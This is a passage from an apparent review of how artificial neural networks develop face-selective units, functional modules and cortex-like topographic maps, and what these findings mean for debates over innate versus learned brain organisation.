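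Lesions showed that the units also had different functions. Prince and colleagues measured recognition by training a classifier to name ImageNet's thousand categories from the network's output, and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses. They switched off all the face units and identified the ten categories whose accuracy fell most. Accuracy on new pictures from these categories fell by 53.2 percentage points. Switching off the scene units instead slightly raised accuracy on the same ten categories. When the researchers switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen units, the loss of accuracy did not vary meaningfully between categories.

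ImageNet has no face category, so losing the face units mainly impaired recognition of dog breeds and of things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Losing the word units affected padlocks, wallets and insects. The deficits were clearly separable, but the lesion experiment did not test whether the network could still tell one person from another. The comparison pictures also did not separate faces from other round objects, so the face units may respond to a simpler property that faces usually have.

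Even so, the units resembled the brain's face region more closely than a network trained on faces did. Prince and colleagues used the face units to predict how strongly the fusiform face area of eight people responded to hundreds of photographs. They allowed only positive weights, so that a scene unit, for instance, could not improve the prediction by indicating when the region would respond weakly. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.58. For another AlexNet, which was trained only to identify people and did so very well, the average was 0.32.

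Gupta and Dobs found something similar with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The three networks whose training included object categories had peak correlations with the recordings of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for the two whose training did not. Adding face identification to object training did not improve the match. Learning about many kinds of things may explain much of how the face region responds to varied pictures, but the finer abilities may require practice with individual people.

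Prince and colleagues come much closer than Dobs and colleagues to a fair test of learnability, because their objective favours no category. The data are a bigger problem, because photographs are sharper and more varied than an infant's view and tend to have an interesting subject in the middle. The study shows that general-purpose learning can produce specialised units from a rich collection of images, but not that an infant's experience would be enough.

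### Networks that have never seen a face

Some selectivity for faces may appear even without experience of faces. Xu and colleagues used a program and two human raters to remove from ImageNet every picture containing a face, including cartoon, monkey and ape faces. After dropping categories with too few pictures left, they trained AlexNet to name objects using the remaining 662,619 photographs in 736 categories. They then looked for face-selective channels in this network and in an ordinary AlexNet. A channel is a group of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image.

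| Measure | Trained without faces | Trained with faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels in the last convolutional layer | 2 | 4 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy at recognising that a picture shows a face | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |

The deprived network was worse at recognising that something was a face but slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because it represented faces much as it represented other objects. Different faces produced less similar activity than in the ordinary network, which made individuals easier to distinguish but faces as a group harder to separate from other things. Only the ordinary network's best face channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to upside-down ones.

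Before testing the networks' abilities, the researchers gave each network new final layers and trained those layers on 70 pictures of faces for the first task and 250 pictures of each person for the second. The results therefore show that features learned from objects can support face recognition after some training on faces. This training may help explain why the deprived network could tell people apart, whereas Dobs and colleagues' object-trained network performed poorly on faces.

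The two face channels are also weaker evidence for a "face module" than they seem. The layer has 256 channels, and the researchers compared responses to 205 categories. If the category each channel responded to most strongly were random, faces would be that category for 256/205 ≈ 1.25 channels on average. Five more networks trained without faces had one or two face channels each, about as many as chance would produce. The face channels also responded more to faces than to objects in a separate set of pictures, so their selectivity was real, but it need not mean that the network had organised itself around anything like a face.

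This result is compatible with the lack of stable face patches in the three macaques raised without seeing faces, because the two studies set very different standards for selectivity. Xu and colleagues counted any channel with a significant preference, and the preferences they found were modest. A face patch contains a great many neurons with similar preferences, and a scan could easily miss a few weakly selective ones. The monkeys had also spent their lives looking at hands, which were important to them, while no category mattered more than another in the network's training. Both studies suggest that strong selectivity for faces depends on seeing them.

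The network weakens the argument for nativism that many readers drew from Sugita's monkeys. Even without an innate face system, an animal that has learned only about other objects could begin to distinguish faces soon after first seeing them.

Khosla and Wehbe provide evidence that the human face region also relies on features that faces share with other objects. They trained networks from random weights to predict how people's fusiform face area responded to thousands of photographs. They then measured the overlap between the part of a picture that drove each predicted response and the part that showed a given thing, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Heads had the highest overlap, with a median of about 0.13. When they trained the network without any pictures of people, heads still had the highest overlap, but it fell to about 0.08. The patterns that produced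 the strongest responses in this second network contained concentric circles.

The way the region responds to other things is enough to predict much of its preference for heads. This was not a test of learning without faces, though, because the network learned to copy responses from adults who had seen faces all their lives. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the region is a filter for general patterns that are typical of faces, rather than domain-specific machinery. A nativist need not accept this, because a mechanism that evolved for faces would also respond to things that look somewhat like them, as pareidolia shows. Sensitivity to shared features therefore does not reveal what the mechanism is for.

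### Language and reasoning in language models

Faces and scenes look different, so it is not surprising that a vision network treats them differently. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether more abstract abilities also separate. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The researchers gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion adjustable weights, 46 tasks in four domains:

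- language, such as making a verb agree with its subject;
- formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and computer code;
- physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float;
- social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

In humans, these domains depend on largely separate networks of brain regions. To find the units that mattered for each task, Han and colleagues used pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each unit as a = (z − z′) × g, where z is the unit's activity on the original problem, z′ is its activity on the altered one, and g is how strongly a small change in the unit's activity would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A unit gets a high score only if its activity differs between the two problems and that difference influences the answer.

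The researchers took the top 0.1% of units for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. For every pair of tasks, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering program that had no information about the domains mostly recovered the four groups, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

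Han and colleagues then lesioned the models by replacing the activity of units important for one task while the model worked on a different task. They replaced it with the activity those units would have had on the altered problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the lesioned units | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
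|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The size of the falls also depends on the method, because the replacement activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the units to zero in one of the models, the fall within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9, although the pattern across domains stayed the same.

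The separation is clearest among the few units that matter most. With the top 0.05% of units, tasks in the same domain shared 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, but with the top 5% they shared only 1.4 times as much. Some of this decline is a mathematical consequence of comparing larger sets, but it is also consistent with small specialised groups operating within a network where tasks share a great deal.

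Tasks in a domain tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap without any specialised reasoning. One of Han and colleagues' answers is a comparison with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but failed at nearly all the reasoning tasks, and only language stood apart from the other domains. They conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. But GPT-2 usually favoured the same answer to both problems in a pair, which makes the comparison less informative, because the method could hardly have located reasoning that the model was not doing.

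A more direct control supports them better. When the researchers grouped the tasks by similarity of wording, the groups had an agreement of only 0.39 with the four domains, even on the best of four measures. Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than their wording predicted. Format could still account for some of the overlap, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. The link to the brain is partly a hypothesis, because many of these tasks have never been studied with brain scans.

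### Energy, wiring and interference

Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy is not necessary for modularity, because language models became modular even though nothing in their training objective penalises having many active units. Brains might still be modular partly to save energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it can save some by activating only a small set of neurons for each kind of task.

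They suggest the cause is interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out who could have done it, what the suspects wanted and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same units handled all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. During training, a change that improved arithmetic could also damage what the model had learned about people. Separate groups of units reduce both problems.

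Two months later, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) reported in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* that a penalty on connection weights can make a large difference. They trained small networks on pairs of binary numbers, a and b, to do five calculations at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). Training minimised E + λP, where E is the average error, P is a penalty based on the size of the weights, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty encourages sparsity by driving unnecessary connections towards zero.

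The researchers then removed or perturbed connections to measure how strongly each one's effect was concentrated on a single calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median modularity score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. The calculations still largely shared the first layer. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks connections without eliminating them, produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers.

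These findings are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, because a penalty can promote modularity without being necessary for it. The penalty applies to connections rather than activity, so it corresponds more closely to the resources needed to grow and maintain nerve fibres than to the energy used in firing. The five calculations also have a lot in common, since a(a + b) requires both addition and multiplication, so separating them has little benefit unless the network has to use fewer connections. Grammar and physics have much less in common. Dobs and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the network that divided had two tasks, recognising faces and recognising objects, that benefit from different features.

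Language models may also face some of these pressures, since developers commonly train them with a mild penalty on the squares of the weights. This kind of penalty had little effect in Shi and colleagues' networks, so it is unlikely to be the main cause, but results from layers of 300 units may not apply to models with billions of weights. Energy use is also only one of several possible pressures. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that became modular under a penalty inspired by random variation in signals.

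In that work, a network that was modular from the start also learned a function of two variables from part of its range and extended it correctly to the rest, which less modular networks failed to do. This gives nativists a reason to expect inborn modules even if learning could produce them, because an animal born with a useful division might learn from less experience.

### Learning from text that people wrote

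Han and colleagues compare their finding to the wings of bats and birds. The two groups evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution to the problem of flight. If brains and language models became modular independently, modularity may be a good solution to the problem of thinking. But people with modular brains wrote most of the text that the models learned from, so the models are not as independent of brains as birds are of bats.

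The training text could have contributed to this specialisation. People sort knowledge into subjects, so arithmetic is concentrated in textbooks, code in software and jealousy in novels. A model trained on such text would often need one kind of reasoning without the others, which makes it easier to keep them separate. Writing might also partly reflect how the writer's brain divides the work, for instance if people tend to finish a calculation before they consider someone's feelings. No one has measured how much either effect matters.

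Much of the division would probably exist no matter who wrote the text, because the rules of addition have little to do with whether a glass will break, and any system that predicts both has to deal with that difference. Shi and colleagues' networks support this view on a small scale, since their data came from arithmetic rather than human writing. A better test would train large models on data that people did not produce, such as recordings of physical events, or on text that mixes the domains so thoroughly that subject matter no longer separates them.

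A language model trains on trillions of words, far more than a child hears, and most of them come from adults who can already reason about numbers, objects and people. So the third step of the learnability argument, that the data are no richer than the learner's own experience, fails for these models. Han and colleagues' result still counts against the idea that a system with specialised parts must have started with them, because the models' architecture doesn't reserve any units for grammar or social reasoning.

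### Separate functions without separate places

All these networks divide by function, whereas the cortex also divides by location. The units within a layer of a language model, or within the later layers of AlexNet, have no position relative to one another. If a programmer shuffled them along with their connections, the network would give the same outputs. Shuffling the cortex's neurons in the same way would badly impair it, because their connections would become longer, taking up more space, using more energy and delaying signals.

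A network can therefore have the functional equivalent of a face region without explaining why face neurons lie together, why they are near the cortex that processes the centre of gaze, or why they are in nearly the same place in everyone. To address those questions, researchers have to give the units positions and make the distance between them matter. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), and the units for language and for reasoning about other minds formed spatially distinct groups.

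## Networks that form maps on a simulated cortical sheet

The units within a layer of an ordinary network have no positions. To form a map, modellers assign each unit fixed coordinates on a flat sheet that represents a stretch of cortex, then add a rule that usually makes neighbouring units respond similarly.

### The first self-organising maps

Modellers simulated how maps form in V1 long before networks could recognise photographs. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg simulated a retina of 19 cells connected to a sheet of 338 cortical cells, and showed it bars at nine different tilts. The connections changed by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. Active cortical cells excited their close neighbours and inhibited cells a little further away. The cortical cells came to prefer particular tilts, with neighbouring cells preferring similar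 ones. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* points out that the simulated retina had only cells that responded to light and none that responded to dark, which limited how selective the cortical cells could become.

Kenneth Miller, Joseph Keller and Michael Stryker modelled ocular dominance columns in 1989. In their model, fibres from the two eyes at first overlap throughout the cortex. Because cells in the same eye tend to fire together and neighbouring cortical cells excite each other, small random differences between the eyes' connections grow until each patch of cortex responds mainly to one eye. The distance over which cortical cells excite each other determines the width of the patches. The model requires only that firing be correlated within each eye, which retinal waves could provide before birth, so it is a model of self-organisation but not necessarily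 of learning from sight.

Teuvo Kohonen reduced this kind of model to a short procedure in 1982. Each unit has a preference w. When an input x arrives, the unit whose preference is closest to it wins, and the units then change their preferences by the rule

new w = w + εh(x − w),

where ε is the learning rate and h is 1 for the winner and smaller for units further away on the sheet.

Suppose five units in a row prefer tilts of 20, 70, 40, 10 and 80 degrees, and the input is a line at 50 degrees. The third unit wins. Let ε be 0.5, and let h be 1 for the winner, 0.5 for the units on either side of it and 0 for the others. The winner moves by 0.5 × 1 × (50 − 40) = 5 degrees, to 45. The second unit moves by 0.5 × 0.5 × (50 − 70) = −5 degrees, to 65, and the fourth by 0.5 × 0.5 × (50 − 10) = 10 degrees, to 20.

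| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Average gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the input | 20 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| After, if only the winner learns | 20 | 70 | 45 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| After, if its neighbours learn too | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 80 | 37.5 |

The row becomes smoother, with a smaller average gap, only when the winner's neighbours learn too. After thousands of inputs at different tilts, with the neighbourhood gradually narrowing, the preferences usually end up in order along the row. The starting values and the sequence of inputs determine whether they run from low to high or from high to low, because nothing in the rule distinguishes one end of the row from the other.

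Kohonen's procedure can also produce pinwheels on a two-dimensional sheet. In V1, pinwheels are points around which the preferred tilts are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. But the early modellers chose features such as tilt and position by hand, so their maps could not show which features a visual system would learn from natural images, or whether those features would produce patches for faces.

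### A map laid over a trained network

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, instead took the features from AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its second-to-last layer describes each image with 4,096 numbers. They ran 50,000 photographs through the network, without changing its weights, and used these numbers as inputs to a Kohonen map of 20 × 20 units.

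Units that preferred animals clustered in one part of the map, and units that preferred inanimate objects in another. The map also separated objects that are big in real life, such as tables, from small ones, such as mugs, even though the pictures were the same size. Neither division appeared when Doshi and Konkle built the map from raw pixels or from an untrained AlexNet, so the trained network must have learned the features behind them.

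To test whether these divisions depended on recognising objects, the researchers used distorted pictures that kept the original textures and rough forms but that people could not identify. The map of preferences for animals over objects hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the maps for distorted and original pictures. The cortex also keeps its layout for such pictures. A division between animals and objects that appears conceptual can therefore come from differences in how they look.

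Clusters for faces and scenes formed too. As in the brain, the face cluster was within the region that responded more to animals, and the scene cluster was within the region that responded more to inanimate things. However, the map lacked the brain's separate cluster for bodies and had a cluster for cars, which the brain does not have. It also divided big animals from small ones, while the human cortex has one zone for animals of all sizes. The mapping procedure did not cause this last difference, because AlexNet's features already lacked the brain's three-way division between animals, big objects and small objects.

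Doshi and Konkle argue that their procedure makes it plausible that areas such as the face region are parts of one smooth map of all objects, rather than separate, specialised modules. They do not offer the procedure as a model of how cortex develops. It adds the map after the network has finished learning, so the layout cannot affect what the network learns.

### Learning features and layout together

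Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, trained a network to learn its features and its map at the same time. They started with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and gave nearly every convolutional layer its own sheet, sized according to human anatomy. The layer that stood for V1, for example, had a sheet of 13 square centimetres, the size of the part of human V1 that handles the central seven degrees of vision.

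Choosing positions for the units was difficult because a convolutional network uses the same weights at every place in the image. If training changes one unit to make it more like its neighbour, it also changes copies of that unit all over the sheet. With random positions, the copies would almost certainly interfere with one another. The researchers therefore prepared the positions in advance:

1. They trained the network on the visual task alone.
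2. They placed its units retinotopically, so that units responding to nearby parts of the image were near each other.
3. They swapped pairs of units within small neighbourhoods, keeping swaps that brought together units with similar responses to striped patterns.
4. They fixed the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again.

The second round of training minimised a combined loss, where a loss is a quantity that training tries to make small:

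L = L_task + Σₖ αₖSLₖ.

L_task measures how badly the network does its visual task, SLₖ is the spatial loss in layer k, and αₖ sets how heavily that loss counts. For each pair of units i in a neighbourhood, the researchers calculated rᵢ, the correlation between the two units' responses across images, and Dᵢ = 1/(dᵢ + 1), where dᵢ is the distance between them. The spatial loss is then

SL = 1 − corr(r, D).

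The loss is 0 when response similarity rises in a straight line with closeness (D), and 1 when the two are unrelated. For example, three pairs of units at distances of 1, 3 and 9 have D values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Response correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.16 would make the loss zero, and so would correlations half as large, because only the relative pattern matters. An earlier version of the loss, which required the correlations to equal the D values, produced much less organised maps for categories.

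For the visual task, Margalit and colleagues used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that, like Prince and colleagues' method, matches altered versions of the same photograph. They trained each type of network on ImageNet from five random starting points and compared the layer that stood for V1 with recordings from macaques.

| Measure | Macaque V1 | Network with α = 0.25 | Network with α = 0 | Untrained network |
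|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Pinwheels, relative to column spacing | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 |
| Share of units or neurons sharply tuned to tilt | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | 1–3% |

The spatial loss greatly improved the map, but it made individual units less selective and reduced object recognition accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%.

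A later layer represented the human ventral temporal cortex. It had patches for faces, bodies, written characters and places, which did not differ significantly in number or size from those in scans of eight people. Units that preferred faces tended to be in the same parts of the sheet as units that preferred bodies, and away from units that preferred places. The network also had patches for objects such as cars and string instruments, which did not appear in the human scans.

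Margalit and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 for the spatial loss by comparing networks with brain data, so the agreement at that value is partly a result of fitting. The agreement is still informative because the same weight suited several measures, including pinwheels in one layer and patches in another. Networks trained without the spatial loss had no organised layout, and the maps deteriorated when its weight was too high. Smooth maps are unsurprising, since the training rewarded smoothness directly. The pinwheels and the number and size of the patches are better evidence, because the loss did not specify them.

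The training task also affected the maps. Training the network to name objects from labels, with the same spatial weight, produced an orientation map that was almost as good, but the smoothness of the face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09 and no category patches formed. One possible reason is that labelled training made the later units respond more independently of one another, which made them harder to arrange smoothly. The result suits empiricists, because infants learn to see without labels.

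Networks trained on noise or simple artificial patterns developed maps like those in V1, but only networks trained on natural photographs from ImageNet also developed maps like those in the ventral temporal cortex. This is consistent with the idea that activity before birth organises V1 and visual experience then produces category-selective regions. It does not establish that sequence, because ImageNet is much richer than an infant's experience.

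### Wiring cost

Smoothness may be useful because it shortens the fibres between neurons that need to exchange signals. Suppose four neurons sit in a row, one unit apart. The two that process faces (F) need a connection to each other, as do the two that process scenes (S). The total length of these connections is 1 + 1 = 2 in the order FFSS and 2 + 2 = 4 in the order FSFS. Keeping fibres short therefore produces clusters without any rule about faces.

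Alexei Koulakov and Dmitri Chklovskii showed in 2001 that a simple model with minimal wiring could reproduce the orientation maps of V1. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019), a forerunner of the work by Margalit and colleagues, applied the same idea to face patches.

In 2022, Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut described the interactive topographic network. Its later layers have connections within and between layers, and training directly penalises these connections according to their length and strength. As in the brain, each unit's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Blauch and colleagues trained the network to recognise faces, objects and scenes, and units that responded most strongly to the same domain formed clusters. Damage to a cluster mainly impaired recognition of that domain.

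This model gives a physical reason for neighbours to respond alike, whereas Margalit and colleagues impose the similarity. But it was trained partly to name individual faces, as was Dobs and colleagues' network. Margalit and colleagues tested a version of the model trained on ImageNet alone. It had smooth category maps and patches of about the right size, but more than twice as many patches as the human brain. Its pattern of similarities between categories also matched the brain less well than their own network's did.

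Margalit and colleagues then estimated how much wiring their network would need. They drew imaginary fibres between the clusters of units that were active together in successive layers, and found that networks with stronger spatial losses needed less fibre. Smoothness within an area can therefore shorten the connections between areas, even when training does not measure their length. However, the network has no connections within a layer, so the estimate leaves out the short local fibres that wiring-cost theories are also meant to explain.

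### Networks without shared weights

Shared weights are biologically implausible, because a neuron cannot copy a learned change to neurons elsewhere. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) removed weight sharing in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. Each unit in their networks learns its own weights and receives input from only a small part of the previous layer. A penalty, again multiplied by a factor α, discourages neighbouring units from having different weights. The researchers trained six-layer networks to name 565 kinds of object.

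The first layer developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and the last layer developed clusters for faces, places and tools. Without the penalty, units with different preferences were scattered among one another. Experience alone did not produce smooth maps in these networks, even though neighbouring points in natural images tend to look alike. The layout appeared early in training, and further training mostly refined the units' preferences within it.

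The penalty had little effect on accuracy. With α = 10, the networks named 36.0% of test images correctly, compared with 36.9% without the penalty and 43.2% for a convolutional network. Lu and colleagues estimated that the penalty reduced energy use by 36%, counting the energy for both firing and signals between units. They also measured how well 30 people recognised objects at 25 places on a screen. How well the networks did at each place correlated with how well people did at 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the convolutional network.

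These networks formed category clusters when trained with labels, and self-supervised training produced a similar layout. Doshi and Konkle's maps were, if anything, slightly clearer with labels. The advantage that Margalit and colleagues found for self-supervised training may therefore depend on their network and spatial loss. In all three studies, self-supervised training was enough to produce category clusters, so an empiricist can explain the clusters without assuming training with labels.

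### Language models and models of several senses

Modellers have since extended the method from vision to language. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave the units of a language model positions and trained it to predict the next word while keeping the responses of nearby units similar. The model developed clusters for different grammatical and semantic categories, which resembled clusters found in the human language system. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model whose units have only local connections, an approach partly inspired by the interactive topographic network. This constraint gave every layer an orderly layout without much loss of performance.

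Rathi and colleagues conclude that a single spatial objective drives the organisation of the human language system. Their result is evidence that such an objective could produce this organisation, but a different mechanism could also make nearby parts of the cortex respond similarly.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* presents Topo-Omni, a model that puts vision, hearing and language on one simulated cortical sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues took an existing model that already handled all three and trained it further on about 4,500 videos, so that it would keep its original outputs while nearby units came to respond alike. The visual part developed clusters for faces, scenes, objects, bodies and words. The auditory part developed clusters for speech and voices, and an orderly map of pitch. When the researchers suppressed the top 10%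 of face-selective units, the model could hardly identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects.

A version of Topo-Omni without the spatial term matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well, so the term mainly rearranged abilities the model already had. Because those abilities came from a model trained on enormous amounts of data, Topo-Omni is useful for studying layout but is a poor test of what a child could learn.

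### What the modellers built in

None of the spatial rules is specific to faces, places or words. A rule that makes neighbouring units similar is domain-general by Laurence and Margolis's definition, even if it is innate, because it works equally well for any content. Topo-Omni supports this reading, since one rule organised sights, sounds and sentences. Nativists who think a face patch requires an innate system for faces therefore have to explain why similar patches appear in networks without one.

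Nativists can fairly reply that the networks begin with a lot of structure. Margalit and colleagues made the sheet retinotopic because newborns' visual cortex is, took the sizes of areas from human anatomy, and prepared the positions using striped patterns, which they compare to retinal waves. Training on the same images without the spatial rule produces no clusters, so experience alone is not enough in these models. Genes could supply such a rule, for example by making neurons connect mostly to their neighbours.

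However, the brain may not use this spatial rule to make its maps. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limitation of their penalty in an earlier version of their work on networks without shared weights. AlKhamissi and colleagues add that developmental gradients, inborn connections and the statistics of experience probably also contribute to the layout of the cortex, and that their model cannot separate these influences.

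### Why regions are in the same place in everyone

Nativists emphasise that category-selective regions appear in the same places in different people. In *Category-Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex Follows Cortical Topology*, Kadipasaoglu, Conner and colleagues (2016) studied this with electrodes on the brains of 26 people. Earlier scans had suggested that the regions are arranged around anatomical landmarks, such as a shallow groove along the fusiform gyrus. According to *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex*, the layout of the visual system is also largely uniform across languages and cultures.

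A rule about smoothness or wiring cannot explain this by itself. Something else must make one arrangement better than its mirror image. In the example with four neurons, the order SSFF needs the same amount of wire as FFSS. The rule favours clusters but does not determine which end of the row will process faces, just as Kohonen's rule does not determine which end will prefer low tilts.

The usual tests of these models do not check whether a map is oriented as it is in the brain. Margalit and colleagues compared their network's category maps with the brain's by smoothness, by the number and area of patches, and by how much different preferences overlap. A network could score just as well on all of these if its whole map were flipped or rotated. The overlap scores do test relative position, and the network correctly put faces near bodies and away from places. AlKhamissi and colleagues state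 that Topo-Omni does not model the precise relative positions of human brain regions. They also decided in advance to put vision beside hearing and language above both. *TopoNets* (2025) describes topographic vision and language models in which each sheet is a layer's list of units reshaped into a rectangle as close to square as possible, so the sheet's edges do not correspond to any direction in the brain.

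The problem becomes practical when researchers want to use a model on a particular brain. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used networks like Margalit's to guide electrical stimulation of monkeys' temporal cortex. They could not work out where to stimulate from the network's coordinates alone, so a few days before each session they recorded neurons' responses to 4,000 images and used them to match parts of the model to parts of the brain.

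An anchor is anything that ties the map to fixed points in the brain. Suppose a fibre bundle carrying detailed central vision enters at the left end of the row of four neurons, one unit from the first neuron, and each face neuron needs a connection to it. With the order FFSS, those connections have lengths of 1 and 2. Adding the 2 units of wiring between the neurons themselves gives a total of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. With SSFF, the connections to the bundle have lengths of 3 and 4, so the total is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The face cluster would therefore form on the left in every brain, even though the bundle carries no information about faces in particular.

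Arcaro and Livingstone accept that experience alone cannot explain why the regions are so consistently placed. They propose that the newborn brain's retinotopic maps act as this kind of anchor.

The networks offer partial support. When Lu and colleagues trained a network on photographs shifted 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the part of the first layer with the most varied units moved in the same direction. This suggests that on a retinotopic sheet, the place where useful information usually appears can determine where the network develops its most detailed processing. The same does not apply to the category clusters in the last layer, where every unit receives input from the whole image, so the face cluster is not linked to the centre of gaze.

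Margalit and colleagues' network has a retinotopic layout, but it put a large patch for places in the middle of the sheet, with face patches on either side. In the brain, faces are associated with central vision and places with the periphery. The likely reason for the difference is that the network was trained on photographs, which are poor approximations of what an infant looks at, and had no control over which part of a scene it saw. Margalit and colleagues leave the relation between categories and the centre of gaze to future work. Training the same network on images centred on the point where an infant was looking would be a fairer test of Arcaro and Livingstone's proposal.

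Something other than retinotopy could anchor the map. Doshi and Konkle gave their map a definite orientation by initially aligning it with the two main dimensions along which AlexNet's features varied, but they chose that alignment themselves. In a real cortex, chemical gradients or long-range connections could provide the anchor. Long-range connections predicted the location of the face response in blind people better than a preference for curves did. An anchoring connection could lead to circuits for social behaviour, or it could carry any detailed image from the centre of gaze. The consistent order of the patches for letters, blocks and cartoon faces in trained monkeys favours the second, more general kind.

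## Structure built into the networks before training

Researchers often call a network "generic" without listing what its standard design assumes about images. If one of those assumptions already contains the structure that the network later shows, training did not produce that structure. Choices modellers make while getting a network to work can also build in the structure before training.

### What a convolutional network assumes

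Most of the vision networks described so far, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, are convolutional. Their designers build in four assumptions:

- Local connections: each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below.
- Shared weights: all the units in a channel use the same weights.
- Pooling: some layers merge the responses of neighbouring units, often by keeping only the strongest, so small shifts in the image matter less.
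- A fixed hierarchy: the layers come in a set order, and units in later layers cover larger parts of the image.

Suppose a layer has one unit for each pixel of a 64 × 64 grey image. If every unit receives input from every pixel, the layer has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million weights to learn. Limiting each unit to a 5 × 5 patch reduces this to about 102,400, and having every unit use the same weights reduces it to 25.

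If the pixels of every training picture were scrambled in the same way, a convolutional network would do much worse, because its design depends on which pixels are neighbours. A fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from the whole layer below, would learn as well as before.

*Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) argues that convolutional networks therefore can't show how a visual system gets its hierarchy and retinotopic layout. This is correct for those two structures, but the objection is weaker for face patches, because local connections and shared weights are not specific to faces.

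### What a vision transformer still assumes

A vision transformer has fewer built-in spatial assumptions than a convolutional network. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's list with a mixture of information from all the patches, weighted according to what the patches contain. A patch can therefore draw on any part of the image from the first layer onwards.

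Pandey and colleagues used transformers with four to six layers and 64 × 64 images split into patches of 8 × 8 pixels. In the untrained networks, the area of the image that influenced a unit hardly grew from one layer to the next. After they trained the networks on simulated retinal waves, the area did grow across layers, so the transformer's design had not fixed this part of the hierarchy.

Transformers have been described as generic learners without built-in domain-specific assumptions. This is fair if "domain" means faces or scenes, but the design of a vision transformer still includes some information about space. It divides each image into patches of neighbouring pixels and processes every patch with the same weights. If the position codes start out random, scrambling the order of whole patches the same way in every image makes no difference to learning, but moving pixels between patches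 does. Some transformers also use position codes that indicate from the start which patches are close together. The designer also chooses the number of layers, so the network has to process images in stages, though training determines what each stage does.

### Learning local connections from data

A network can learn at least one of these assumptions. In 2022 Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained fully connected networks to distinguish two kinds of artificial image. Many units developed local receptive fields, so each responded to only a small part of the image, and together these fields covered the whole image. The network came to resemble a convolutional one, although every unit started with connections to every pixel.

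Pandey and colleagues note that the result required images with "non-Gaussian, higher-order local structure", which means regularities among nearby pixels, such as sharp edges in natural photographs, that correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture. When Ingrosso and Goldt used images with the same pairwise correlations but without this structure, the receptive fields spread across the image.

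An empiricist can therefore argue that local connections need not be innate. In the brain, though, chemical gradients lay out a rough map before the eyes can see, so the cortex does not have to learn from images which parts of the retina are neighbours. The experiment also used simple networks and artificial images, and did not show that a network can learn a whole convolutional hierarchy this way.

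### Face units without training

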